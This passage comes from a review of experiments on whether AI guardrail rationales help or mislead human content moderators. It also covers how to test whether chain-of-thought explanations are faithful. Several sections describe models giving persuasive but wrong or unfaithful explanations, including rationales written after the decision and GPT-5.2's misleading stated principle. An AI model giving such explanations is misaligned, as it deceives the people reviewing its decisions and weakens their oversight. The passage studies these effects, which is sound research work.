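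Accuracy did not change significantly even on those posts. The 25 moderators made about 2,000 judgments of harmless posts in each setting, so a large effect in either direction would probably have shown up. The explanations did not lead many moderators to uphold false alarms, nor did they help moderators catch more of them. They only helped moderators find words faster that they would have found anyway.

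Highlighting can also fail to help, depending on what it shows. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed 283 crowdworkers 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate related to COVID-19. Only six were hateful according to the gold labels. One group saw only the classifier's label. A second group also saw a saliency map, which highlights the words that most influenced the classifier. A third saw a counterfactual, a small edit to the tweet that would have reversed the label, such as changing "chinese virus" to "corona virus".

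Neither explanation led to significantly higher accuracy than the label alone. The paper reports that workers were more accurate with saliency maps than with counterfactuals, with averages of 47.6% and 46.5%. Given the spread it reports, that gap would be an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations, but the paper reports 0.34, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong. A worker who accepted all 12 labels would have scored 50%, which is higher than both reported averages.

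Saliency maps and counterfactuals describe the classifier. They show which words prompted the flag, but the workers could already see those words and needed to decide whether the tweet used them hatefully. The markings in Calabrese and colleagues' study describe the post itself by identifying the role each phrase plays under the policy, which may be why moderators found them worth using.

### Unequal effects on moderators

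Nguyen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether explanations affect some moderators worse than others. About half of their participants were Asian, the group that the tweets attacked. Asian and non-Asian workers did not differ significantly in accuracy, but they did differ in distress and speed.

Before and after the task, workers rated six negative feelings, such as sadness and fear, on a five-point scale. The total score rose by an average of 3.4 points with the label alone and 1.7 points with saliency maps. The researchers suggest that highlighting let people glance at a few words without reading the whole tweet. With counterfactuals, the total rose by 4.1 points among Asian workers and 1.7 among the others. The Asian workers were also faster in this condition, taking 257 seconds for the 12 tweets compared with 349 for the others.

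A company that looked only at speed might therefore assign hateful posts to the people they hurt most. The workers who saw counterfactuals also ended up agreeing slightly more with stereotyped statements about Asian countries than the label-only group did, possibly because some of the edited tweets were still offensive even though the classifier now treated them as acceptable.

These findings are tentative. The researchers ran many comparisons, and most of the significant results have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, so a few may be due to chance. But the findings show that a rationale can have drawbacks that accuracy scores don't measure.

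### Complementary value

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, turned the idea of supplying what is missing into something that a model can learn. They consider a person who has a text and an earlier recommendation about it, such as a guardrail's label. A signal is a short finding from the text, for example "promotes violence". Its complementary value is the improvement that it makes possible over the recommendation alone:

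*V* = E[*U*(*d*(*s*, *z*), *y*)] − E[*U*(*d*(*z*), *y*)]

Here *z* is the recommendation, *s* is the signal and *y* is the gold label. *U* is the payoff, which here is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. *d* is the best decision an ideal reader could make knowing only what is in the brackets and how often each combination of signal and recommendation goes with each gold label. E is the average over all cases.

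Suppose a guardrail flags 50 of 100 posts, and is right about 40 of the flagged posts and 40 of the others. With the labels alone, an ideal reader does best by following them, and gets 80 right. Suppose also that 10 of the flagged posts are about computing, and 8 of those 10 are harmless. A reader who also sees the signal "about computing" should overrule the flag on all 10. The reader then gets 8 of those right, along with 38 of the other 40 flagged posts and 40 of the unflagged ones, for a total of 86. The signal therefore has a complementary value of 6 percentage points.

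If the signal "contains violent words" applies to all 50 flagged posts and to none of the others, it predicts harm fairly well but has zero complementary value. It would not change any decision, because the label already carries the same information. A rationale that only repeats what triggered the flag has the same problem.

Complementary value is similar to usefulness, but it assumes an ideal reader. Real annotators may overlook or misunderstand a valuable signal. They may also benefit from a signal that would be worthless to an ideal reader who had studied the whole text, because people miss things in what they read.

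### Training explanations to improve decisions

The training methods for reasoning guardrails reward a correct label or an explanation that agrees with the label. Guo and colleagues instead reward an explanation for improving the decision someone could make with it. Their system, ComplLLM, is based on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

First, the base model lists the findings in each training text, and the researchers estimate how likely each gold label is, given those findings and the earlier recommendation. For each text, they then look for the smallest set of findings that would most improve on the recommendation, and train the model to produce that set. Finally, the model proposes findings on its own. Its reward is proportional to the improvement they make possible, and it gets no reward for a finding that isn't in the text. If no finding would help, it gets the full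 reward for proposing nothing.

No human reader takes part in this training, so the researchers tested the result on 232 people. Each person read 28 conversations between a human and a chatbot and judged whether the last reply in each was toxic. The gold label was the majority vote of a large pool of annotators. The earlier recommendation came from the pool's largest demographic group, Asian millennial women with at least a college degree.

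According to the paper, participants always saw the conversation and this earlier label. They judged seven conversations under each of four conditions, in varying order, with the following results.

| Additional help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Features that predict toxicity, chosen without regard to the earlier label | 48.0% |
| A toxic or non-toxic prediction from another model | 48.2% |
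| ComplLLM's signals | 60.9% |

The gain from ComplLLM's signals is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from 56.7% to 65.1%, and none of the other intervals goes above 53.9%. The direct prediction, a control of the kind that *BiasX* lacked, came from a model trained to predict the gold label, yet it did not help. So it is hard to argue that ComplLLM's signals worked only by hinting at an answer.

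It is less clear that ComplLLM's signals helped because they were complementary. The other set of features had little complementary value and didn't help, which fits the theory. But ComplLLM's signals also came with a short excerpt from the conversation and a sentence of explanation, whereas the paper describes the others only as features. The other features might have helped too if they had been presented the same way.

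### Why the participants scored near chance

Accuracy of about 50% on a yes-or-no question is no better than guessing. The low scores are strange because the earlier label matched the gold label for 84.7% of the conversations in the dataset, so participants could have scored about that well by copying it. They also had an incentive to score well, since they earned 10 cents for each correct answer.

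Unusually hard conversations should not explain this result, because Guo and colleagues say they drew each block of seven at random from the dataset, separately for each participant. Participants may have distrusted the earlier label, especially as Guo and colleagues presented the hints as a way to catch labelling errors. They may also have had their own idea of what counts as toxic, because they had to match a majority opinion rather than apply a written policy. But neither explanation readily accounts for a score as low as 50%, and the paper does not discuss the gap.

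Adding ComplLLM's signals to the earlier label would raise an ideal reader's accuracy by about 3 points, from 84.7% to 87.8%, but the participants gained 11 points. They could gain that much only because they had been making poor use of the conversation and the label, so the signals must have done more than correct the label's mistakes.

This fits another of the paper's experiments, where a language model was the reader and had to predict whether a conference had accepted a scientific paper. The model already had the paper and its reviews, but adding signals taken from those reviews raised its accuracy from 76.6% to 78.9%. The signals contained nothing new, so they must have helped by directing the model's attention to what mattered.

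The human result therefore shows that well-chosen explanations can help people who would otherwise do little better than guess. Even then, the participants scored about 24 points below what they should have got by copying the label. The study is weak evidence about annotators who are already competent, such as the Snapchat moderators.

### Law-school questions and visual puzzles

The clearest evidence that explanations can improve judgment comes from outside content moderation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six of the answers were right. One group of 20 saw only the answers. Of the other three groups, one also saw the model's stated probability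 for each option, one saw an expert's explanation, and one saw the model's explanation.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted it when right | Corrected it when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. If the explanations had only made the answers more persuasive, students would have corrected fewer of the wrong ones. They were also the only group to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

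The study was small, with 20 students in each group and ten questions. The paper also reports the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for the correction of wrong answers, which is probably a copying error. But the 24-point gap in accuracy is large, and the label-only condition means the AI's answer alone can't account for it.

The explanations may have worked because the researchers had ChatGPT-5 write one or two sentences about every answer option. Even when the model picked the wrong option, the student could read a short account of the right one. The explanations may also have made the questions easier to follow, since LSAT questions are dense and the researchers required students to know English well enough but did not test them.

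Explanations did not help on the other task, a set of puzzles in which people work out which panel completes a pattern of shapes. A separate group of 100 students scored 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and no form of additional help was significantly better than the AI's answer alone. Students who read a language model's explanations corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, the lowest of any group, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. That difference could be chance, since the overall test across the groups narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.055).

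In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either text or a heatmap of the image. They could change their answers at each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the AI's answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

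Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. They also point out that a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the explanations for the puzzles. The researchers also prompted it differently, asking for the logic behind its chosen answer rather than a comment on each option. Text moderation is verbal, like the LSAT task, but most guardrail rationales defend a single answer, as the puzzle explanations did.

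### Reporting illegal content

Defending a single answer can do harm when the answer is wrong. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and give their reasons. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, built a mock social network to test whether AI could help people do this. The 450 participants, recruited in Germany, had to find the two illegal posts among 12 and choose the part of German law that each one broke.

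A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw one suggested law with a short rationale, much as a moderator might see a guardrail's label. The rest saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected in advance. In both groups with AI help, the researchers made the AI right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

When the AI was right, participants chose the correct law 86.7% of the time with the single suggestion and 82.0% of the time with the arguments, a difference that was not significant. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 46.0% and 74.0%. If those rates held elsewhere, the single suggestion would lead to more correct choices only where the AI was right more than about 86% of the time. When the AI was right, the median decision took 204 seconds with the single suggestion and 236 seconds with the arguments.

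The arguments themselves may not have been what protected people from the AI's mistakes. Only the screen with the single suggestion highlighted an answer, so removing the highlight might have been enough. The study also had no condition that showed the suggested law without a rationale, so we can't tell whether the rationale made wrong suggestions more or less harmful.

Participants also had to write their own reasons for each report, and AI help made no clear difference to those reasons. According to the paper's abstract, a single suggestion can make them worse, but the paper's tests showed no significant differences between the three groups.

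Participants handled the AI's mistakes much better when it suggested an irrelevant law, such as one on private photographs for a post that incited hatred. They did worst when it suggested a closely related law, such as the one against inciting crime. A rationale for that law could describe the post accurately without explaining how the two offences differed, which participants most needed to know.

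## The case that rationales persuade whether or not they are right

A guardrail writes rationales for its wrong labels as well as its right ones, and a language model can argue fluently for either. If annotators find both kinds convincing, they will accept more of the guardrail's labels, both right and wrong, but be no better at telling the two apart, an ability researchers call discrimination.

In most experiments, explanations raise agreement with the AI. The results differ on whether agreement rises as much when the AI is wrong as when it is right, which determines how far the persuasion view holds.

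### Arguing both sides of a tweet

In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) took 100 tweets from a public dataset in which three people had labelled each tweet. They told GPT-3 to explain why each tweet was hateful, and separately why it was not, so half of its explanations supported the wrong label.

The researchers recruited 2,400 people in the United States, each of whom rated one tweet from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). Some saw no explanation, while others saw a short argument, a longer step-by-step argument, or the arguments for both sides next to each other. The table gives the average ratings, grouped by the tweets' gold labels.

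| Explanation shown | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short argument that the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Short argument that it is not | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both short arguments | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step-by-step argument that the tweet is hateful | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step-by-step argument that it is not | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Both step-by-step arguments | 3.13 | 4.11 |

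The short arguments fit the persuasion view well. Wrong arguments raised the ratings of non-hateful tweets by 0.48 points and lowered those of hateful tweets by 0.39. Raters scored the two kinds of tweet 0.80 points apart without help, but almost the same when every tweet came with a wrong argument.

The step-by-step arguments support this case less well. Correct ones moved ratings by 0.47 and 0.43 points in the right direction, but wrong ones moved them by only 0.09 and 0.15, neither of which was significant. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's long arguments for the wrong side were too convoluted to convince people. A current model would probably write clearer ones, so its wrong arguments may be more persuasive than GPT-3's were in 2023.

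The study also had no label-only condition. A typical argument began "This tweet is hateful because", so raters may have followed the verdict and paid little attention to the reasons.

### What the 20% figure counts

Wang and colleagues also report that the explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. They counted ratings of 1 or 2 as "non-hateful" and 4 or 5 as "hateful", and took the majority of the three raters for each tweet. They recorded a misclassification whenever this majority differed from the majority among people who had seen no explanation. They did not compare people's answers with the gold labels, so the 20% figure is not an error rate.

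The people without explanations also made many mistakes. Their average rating for the non-hateful tweets was 3.16, slightly on the hateful side of the scale. If an explanation led raters to the correct label for one of these tweets, the method counted the correction as a misclassification.

Other changes probably had nothing to do with the explanations. Each version of the task had different raters, and the original labellers had disagreed about half of the tweets. In one tweet, a user told readers to "maybe ban the nazis" before worrying about the user's own posts. Without an explanation, the tweet's ratings were 2, 2 and 4, so replacing one rater could have reversed the majority.

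The study didn't include a second group without explanations, which would have shown how often the majority changes by chance. The results for the paired short arguments suggest that it changes often, since average ratings moved by 0.02 points or less but Wang and colleagues counted many misclassifications. The average ratings are therefore better evidence of persuasion than the 20% figure.

### Exam problems that readers could not solve

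People who can work out an answer themselves may ignore the explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to prevent this by giving high-school graduates problems they probably couldn't solve. The problems were in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and came from JEE Advanced, an Indian engineering entrance exam. The graduates knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to check the answer.

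Each participant judged whether eight AI answers were correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Four of the answers were right. All eight came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the mistakes were the model's own.

The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw R1's full reasoning, and the third saw the answers with a summary of that reasoning. The last two groups saw text that another model wrote afterwards, which defended the answer for one group and argued both for and against it for the other.

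| Shown with the answer | Accepted it when right | Accepted it when wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning and one-sided arguments made people accept more answers whether or not they were correct, and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though right answers gained much more. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. It matched the two-sided arguments on the measure in the last column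 and on overall accuracy, which was 60.4% with either.

The paper also defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In its results, false trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, although the paper says that full reasoning and one-sided arguments increased it.

Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so a difference of up to about 14 points between two groups could be chance. The researchers report no significance tests for these figures. People in every group accepted about half of the wrong answers, and none of the explanations changed that rate by close to 14 points. The study is therefore weak evidence that explanations make people more gullible, but it gives little reason to think they help people catch mistakes.

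People who saw R1's full reasoning were more likely to accept an answer when the reasoning seemed clear to them. After each problem, they said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they said it had, and 35.6% when they said it hadn't. The gap was much smaller among people who saw arguments for and against, who accepted 59.7% and 50.9%.

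### Arguments for and against

If a one-sided argument pulls people towards its conclusion, an argument for the other side might pull them back. This seems to have happened in Wang and colleagues' study, where ratings hardly changed when people saw both short arguments. Showing both sides protected raters from bad arguments, but it also removed the benefit of good ones. Raters who saw both separated hateful from non-hateful tweets no better (a gap of 0.83 points) than people who saw neither argument (0.80). When every short argument was right, the gap was 1.21 points.

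Palod and colleagues' results suggest a similar trade-off. People who saw arguments for both sides accepted wrong answers 11.1 percentage points less often than people who saw one-sided arguments, but they also accepted right answers 6.3 points less often. At those rates, two-sided arguments lead to more correct judgments only if the AI is right less than about 64% of the time. In Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment on reporting illegal posts, the equivalent threshold was about 86%. The two tasks are very different and Palod and colleagues' groups were small, so neither threshold is a guide for a particular guardrail.

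Two-sided arguments may also help some people more than others. Among participants who thought they could solve a problem given more time, accuracy was 64.0% with two-sided arguments and 47.4% with the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 61.5% with two-sided arguments and 80.0% with the answer alone. The second comparison rests on few judgments, but experienced moderators are more like this second group, so a list of possible objections might make them doubt a correct judgment.

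Research on two-sided evidence without a recommendation has had mixed results. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people who received evidence for and against each possibility did not make significantly better decisions and engaged little with the evidence. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that people who received evidence about each possibility were less likely to reject correct AI advice than people who saw only an explanation of the AI's recommendation.

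A case against an answer is only useful if it contains a real objection. In an example from Palod and colleagues' study, the AI had solved an integral correctly, so the case against it listed mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but a careful reader could see that the solution contained none of them. For the Linux question, the case against the guardrail's label would be decisive, because a child process is a program. A model that can't find this objection will offer a vaguer one, and the annotator may learn nothing from it.

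Rationales can also be too long for people to read in full. Wang and colleagues' paired step-by-step arguments averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received them did not scroll to the end. Reading 173 words takes around 40 seconds, more than twice as long as the Snapchat moderators in Calabrese and colleagues' study spent on a whole post.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether links to sources protect people from wrong answers better than explanations do. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Theta's answers came with an explanation, with links to sources, with both or with neither.

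| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised people's agreement with right answers by 11.0 points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. The wrong answers were already tempting, so agreement with them had less room to rise. People also became more confident in their final answers, including when Theta had misled them.

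Sources on their own raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this gap may reflect how careful they were.

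In moderation, the closest equivalent to a source is probably the policy. A guardrail could show the exact rule it applied so that the annotator can compare it with the post. But many of the Snapchat moderators ignored the written rule unless they were in doubt, much as most of Kim and colleagues' participants ignored the links.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, so those questions may have been easier. But the result fits the findings on GPT-3's convoluted arguments about tweets, where readers also seemed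 to notice that something was wrong.

This suggests a drawback to training a guardrail to write explanations that agree with its labels, as GuardAdvisor's developers did. When a label is wrong, an explanation that contradicted it might have warned the annotator.

### Wrong labels with and without reasons

None of these results show how much harm a wrong rationale adds to a wrong label when people judge online content. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. In the experiment, 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their ratings. One group saw only the verdict, and the other also saw an explanation by GPT-3. The researchers deliberately made some verdicts wrong.

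The table gives the final ratings implied by the paper's regression.

| AI feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

A wrong verdict alone cut the gap in believability between true and false headlines from 1.94 points to 0.22. Adding an explanation to the wrong verdict shifted the gap another 0.50 points in the same direction, so people found the false headlines more believable than the true ones. When the verdict was right, an explanation widened the gap by only 0.22 points. Per headline, explanations therefore did more harm with a wrong verdict than good with a right one.

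The result did not hold when another 610 people did the same task with trivia statements. Adding explanations to a wrong verdict had no significant effect, but the verdict alone raised the average rating of false statements from 2.29 to 3.48. People may have had few opinions about the trivia, so the verdict could persuade them without reasons. If that is right, a wrong rationale does the most harm to annotators who would otherwise have trusted their own judgment.

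Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Honest explanations often supported what people already believed, which left less to change, so the result doesn't mean that false arguments are more convincing in themselves.

As in the other studies, people believed false headlines less when an explanation's conclusion did not follow from its premises. The difference was 0.35 points, and there was no clear effect for true headlines. People who said they knew a topic well were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. However, they rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a confident explanation may itself have made them feel well informed.

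### Explanations in good faith

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o predicted whether people earned above a certain income or whether students would pass a course, and explained its predictions. Nobody told it which side to take, and it was right between 67% and 76% of the time. The 320 participants made their own decisions about 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been correct.

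Some participants saw only the predictions. Others also saw explanations that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups, but people followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone. The mildly persuasive style had a similar effect that fell just short of significance, and the effect seemed to fade with the extreme style.

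The researchers then looked at where the extra agreement came from, which they had not planned to do. Much of it was agreement with wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy didn't rise. Guardrail rationales tend to be short and matter-of-fact, like the neutral explanations, so their plain style doesn't guarantee that they avoid this effect.

The explanations had little chance to help in this task, though, because participants could already see all the facts about each person in a table, and the explanations mostly drew on the same facts. If explanations work by supplying missing information, we should expect little improvement here.

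*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports the same pattern in a real competition. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 proposals for a global health challenge. Some worked without AI, some saw its recommendations, and some also saw written explanations. People who saw AI recommendations made better decisions than those who worked without AI. Adding explanations made people follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions further. The researchers also warn that explanations may have led people to reject unusual proposals with high potential.

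Older kinds of explanation have produced similar results. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found no benefit from explaining a prediction by its most important features or by similar examples, and examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations improved crowdworkers' decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, with no noticeable change in overall performance.

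### Assigned arguments and real mistakes

Supporters of rationales can object that many of these experiments forced the AI to mislead people. Wang and colleagues told GPT-3 which side of each tweet to argue, and Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why a given wrong answer was correct. Danry and colleagues generated several explanations for each headline and selected the most relevant and least repetitive. A guardrail explains its own label, which is usually correct.

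The objection is fair about how often people will see a misleading rationale, but weaker about what happens when they do. A guardrail that has mislabelled a post will normally produce a rationale supporting the wrong label, especially if its developer followed OpenAI's advice to have it decide first and then justify briefly. Kim and colleagues also say that their assigned explanations resembled the ones ChatGPT gave when they simply asked it the question.

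Experiments that assign the model a side may understate how well wrong rationales persuade. GPT-3 was instructed to argue that some tweets were not hateful when all three original labellers had called them hateful. A modern guardrail would seldom mislabel those tweets. It is more likely to mislabel a post when the wrong label is plausible, and annotators should find it harder to spot the mistake in a rationale for such a label. On the other hand, a guardrail's rationale for a label it chose itself might express doubt about a difficult post, while a rationale written to argue an assigned side probably would not.

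Another objection is that most of the studies are not about moderation. Wang and colleagues did use hateful tweets, but their raters were crowdworkers who each judged one tweet. Professional moderators may be harder to persuade. Wrong explanations made crowdworkers less accurate in *BiasX* but had no significant effect on the accuracy of the Snapchat moderators.

The difference may depend on whether readers can check the explanation. Moderators can read the post and know the policy, whereas Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that people couldn't check. But even an experienced moderator will sometimes face unfamiliar slang or a technical question like the one about Linux. Those are the posts where a moderator most needs a good explanation and where a persuasive but wrong one is most dangerous.

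### When the guardrail is usually right

If a guardrail is usually right, persuading people to agree with it will usually make their labels more accurate. In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations raised accuracy by 11.0 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If the same changes held for a guardrail that was right 90% of the time, the rationales would raise annotators' accuracy by about 9.4 points:

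0.9 × 11.0 − 0.1 × 4.6 ≈ 9.4

But the annotators would catch fewer of the guardrail's mistakes, about 17 in 100 instead of 22. If a company employs people mainly to find those mistakes, the rationales would make them worse at that job even though their overall accuracy rose.

The finding most likely to carry over is that rationales increase agreement. Marusich and colleagues found this in an experiment where the AI was usually right and its explanations weren't designed to mislead, and Lane and colleagues found it in the competition they studied. The size of the effect is much less certain. Even in Marusich and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong about a quarter of the time or more, so the results don't show how people behave when mistakes are rare.

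A guardrail can also be right about most messages but wrong about most of the ones it flags. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, LeanGuard labelled more than 98% correctly, but fewer than a third of its flags were right. Moderators who review only flagged messages would see a less reliable AI than participants did in the studies by Kim and colleagues and Palod and colleagues, where half of the answers were right. A 50% error rate is unrealistically high for annotators who recheck a whole dataset, but it may be too low for these moderators.

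In a queue of flagged messages, every rationale argues that the message is unsafe. The closest match is Wang and colleagues' test of arguments that a tweet was hateful, in which the effect depended on the style of argument. Short arguments made non-hateful tweets seem more hateful and didn't change the ratings of hateful ones, so in such a queue they would only have made judgments worse. Step-by-step arguments raised the ratings of hateful tweets by 0.43 points and those of non-hateful tweets by only 0.09.

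## Whether a rationale shows why the guardrail decided

Annotators can't tell from the screen whether the guardrail's label depended on the reason given in its rationale. If they knew that it did, they could judge the label by judging the reason, and look at the post again when the reason was bad.

Suppose two guardrails flag the question about killing a child process in Linux, and both write "The request breaks the rule on violence against minors." The first interpreted "child" as a minor and applied the rule. The second flags any text in which "kill" and "child" appear close together, and added the sentence afterwards. Because the annotator sees the same screen for both, they have to give both rationales the same faithfulness score, although only the first is faithful. The guardrails differ in how they would label other texts, or this text with different reasoning, which the annotator can't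 see from one screen.

### What annotators can check

Annotators can still check whether a rationale supports the label, quotes and describes the content correctly, and applies the right clause of the policy. The rationale about minors supports the label but does not apply the right clause.

These checks catch real faults. *ConsisGuard* reports that some guardrails identified a harm in their reasoning but gave the label "safe", while others favoured a harmless reading but gave the label "unsafe". An annotator could spot either fault without knowing anything about the model. However, the paper used AI judges to measure these faults, and it acknowledges that more checking by people would strengthen its results.

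A rationale can pass all these checks and still be unfaithful. The same developers warn that a guardrail may learn to write plausible rationales while deciding through a partly separate internal process. When they trained a guardrail on pairs of better and worse answers instead of using their own method, ConsisGuard, its rationales for prompts scored higher for consistency (9.65, against 9.36 for ConsisGuard). But this training did less to align the parts of the network that the developers associate with reasoning and with deciding. ConsisGuard had an advantage on this second measure because it trains directly for that alignment.

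Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, found a similar split in models that judge whether an image is persuasive. They measured whether a rationale described the image correctly, whether the decision agreed with the rationale, and whether the decision changed when they edited the visual evidence that the rationale cited. Training on varied rationales improved the first two measures but somewhat worsened the third, the only one of the three that a reader can't check.

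Annotators' ratings don't show whether an explanation gives the model's actual reason for its decision either. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators gave lower content scores to explanations of hate-speech labels when the label was wrong. They were reacting to the wrong labels, and an explanation of a wrong label can still accurately describe why the model chose it.

### Editing the reasoning

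Researchers can test whether a guardrail's written reasoning affects its label by changing the reasoning and leaving the content it judged alone. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a method of inserting the edited reasoning as the start of the model's own answer, so the model can add only the verdict. For example, if a guardrail wrote "a child process is a program" and answered "safe", researchers could change "program" to "minor" and see whether the label changed.

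Reasoning often ends with a conclusion such as "so the request is harmless", which complicates editing it. If researchers change the conclusion too, the guardrail may simply copy the new one. If they leave it in place, the reasoning contradicts itself. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids both problems by corrupting one step and cutting everything after it.

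Even a careful edit to the stated reasoning may exaggerate how much the answer depends on it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) points out that a model may change its answer because the edited text no longer makes sense. The researchers therefore intervened inside the model, using made-up tasks in which changing one reasoning step should lead to a particular new answer, and checked whether the model gave that answer. Ordinary text edits overstated how much the answer depended on the stated steps. The more capable of the two models tested relied on its steps more, while the weaker model's reasoning became narration rather than a basis for its answers as the tasks got harder. This is a concern for guardrails because developers usually build them on small models.

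A guardrail also has only two labels, so almost any edit could flip its label. Researchers would need to test many edits, including some that should not change the label.

An edit that has no effect can be ambiguous too. *RFEval* (2026) counts a model as faithful only if its reasoning and answer take the same position and planting a contrary argument changes that position in either one. By that standard, a guardrail that correctly rejected the planted argument and kept the right label would look unfaithful.

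Editing ThinkGuard's critique can't change its label, because Wen and colleagues have the model write the critique after the label. The critique might still accurately report what produced the label, just as people can correctly describe a decision after making it. To find out, researchers have to change the content being classified.

### Changing the content

Suppose ThinkGuard flagged the Linux question and its critique said the request targets a minor. Researchers could replace "child process" with "worker process", another ordinary Linux term. If the label stayed "unsafe", the critique would be wrong about why ThinkGuard flagged the question. If the label changed to "safe", the result would fit the critique, but it would also fit the remark about "kill" and "child" appearing close together. Researchers could use the sentence about tomato plants to distinguish between the two explanations.

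*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) uses two measures that would suit this kind of test: how often the decision changes in the direction the researchers predicted, and how often the model's new rationale mentions the factor they changed. If the label often changes but the rationale seldom mentions that factor, the rationale is leaving out something that affected the decision.

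*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports a misleading explanation from GPT-5.2. The model was given a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, the model chose to swerve. The first explanation was clear and matched the decision, and only the second case showed that it was misleading.

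Deleting a slur to test a rationale can leave nonsense, as *LIME-LLM* (2026) notes, and the model may react to the nonsense. Replacing the slur with a neutral word is a better test. The scoring can also be too generous. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) acknowledges that checking whether an explanation mentions the changed word would give credit even if the explanation called that word irrelevant.

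### Predicting what the guardrail will do next

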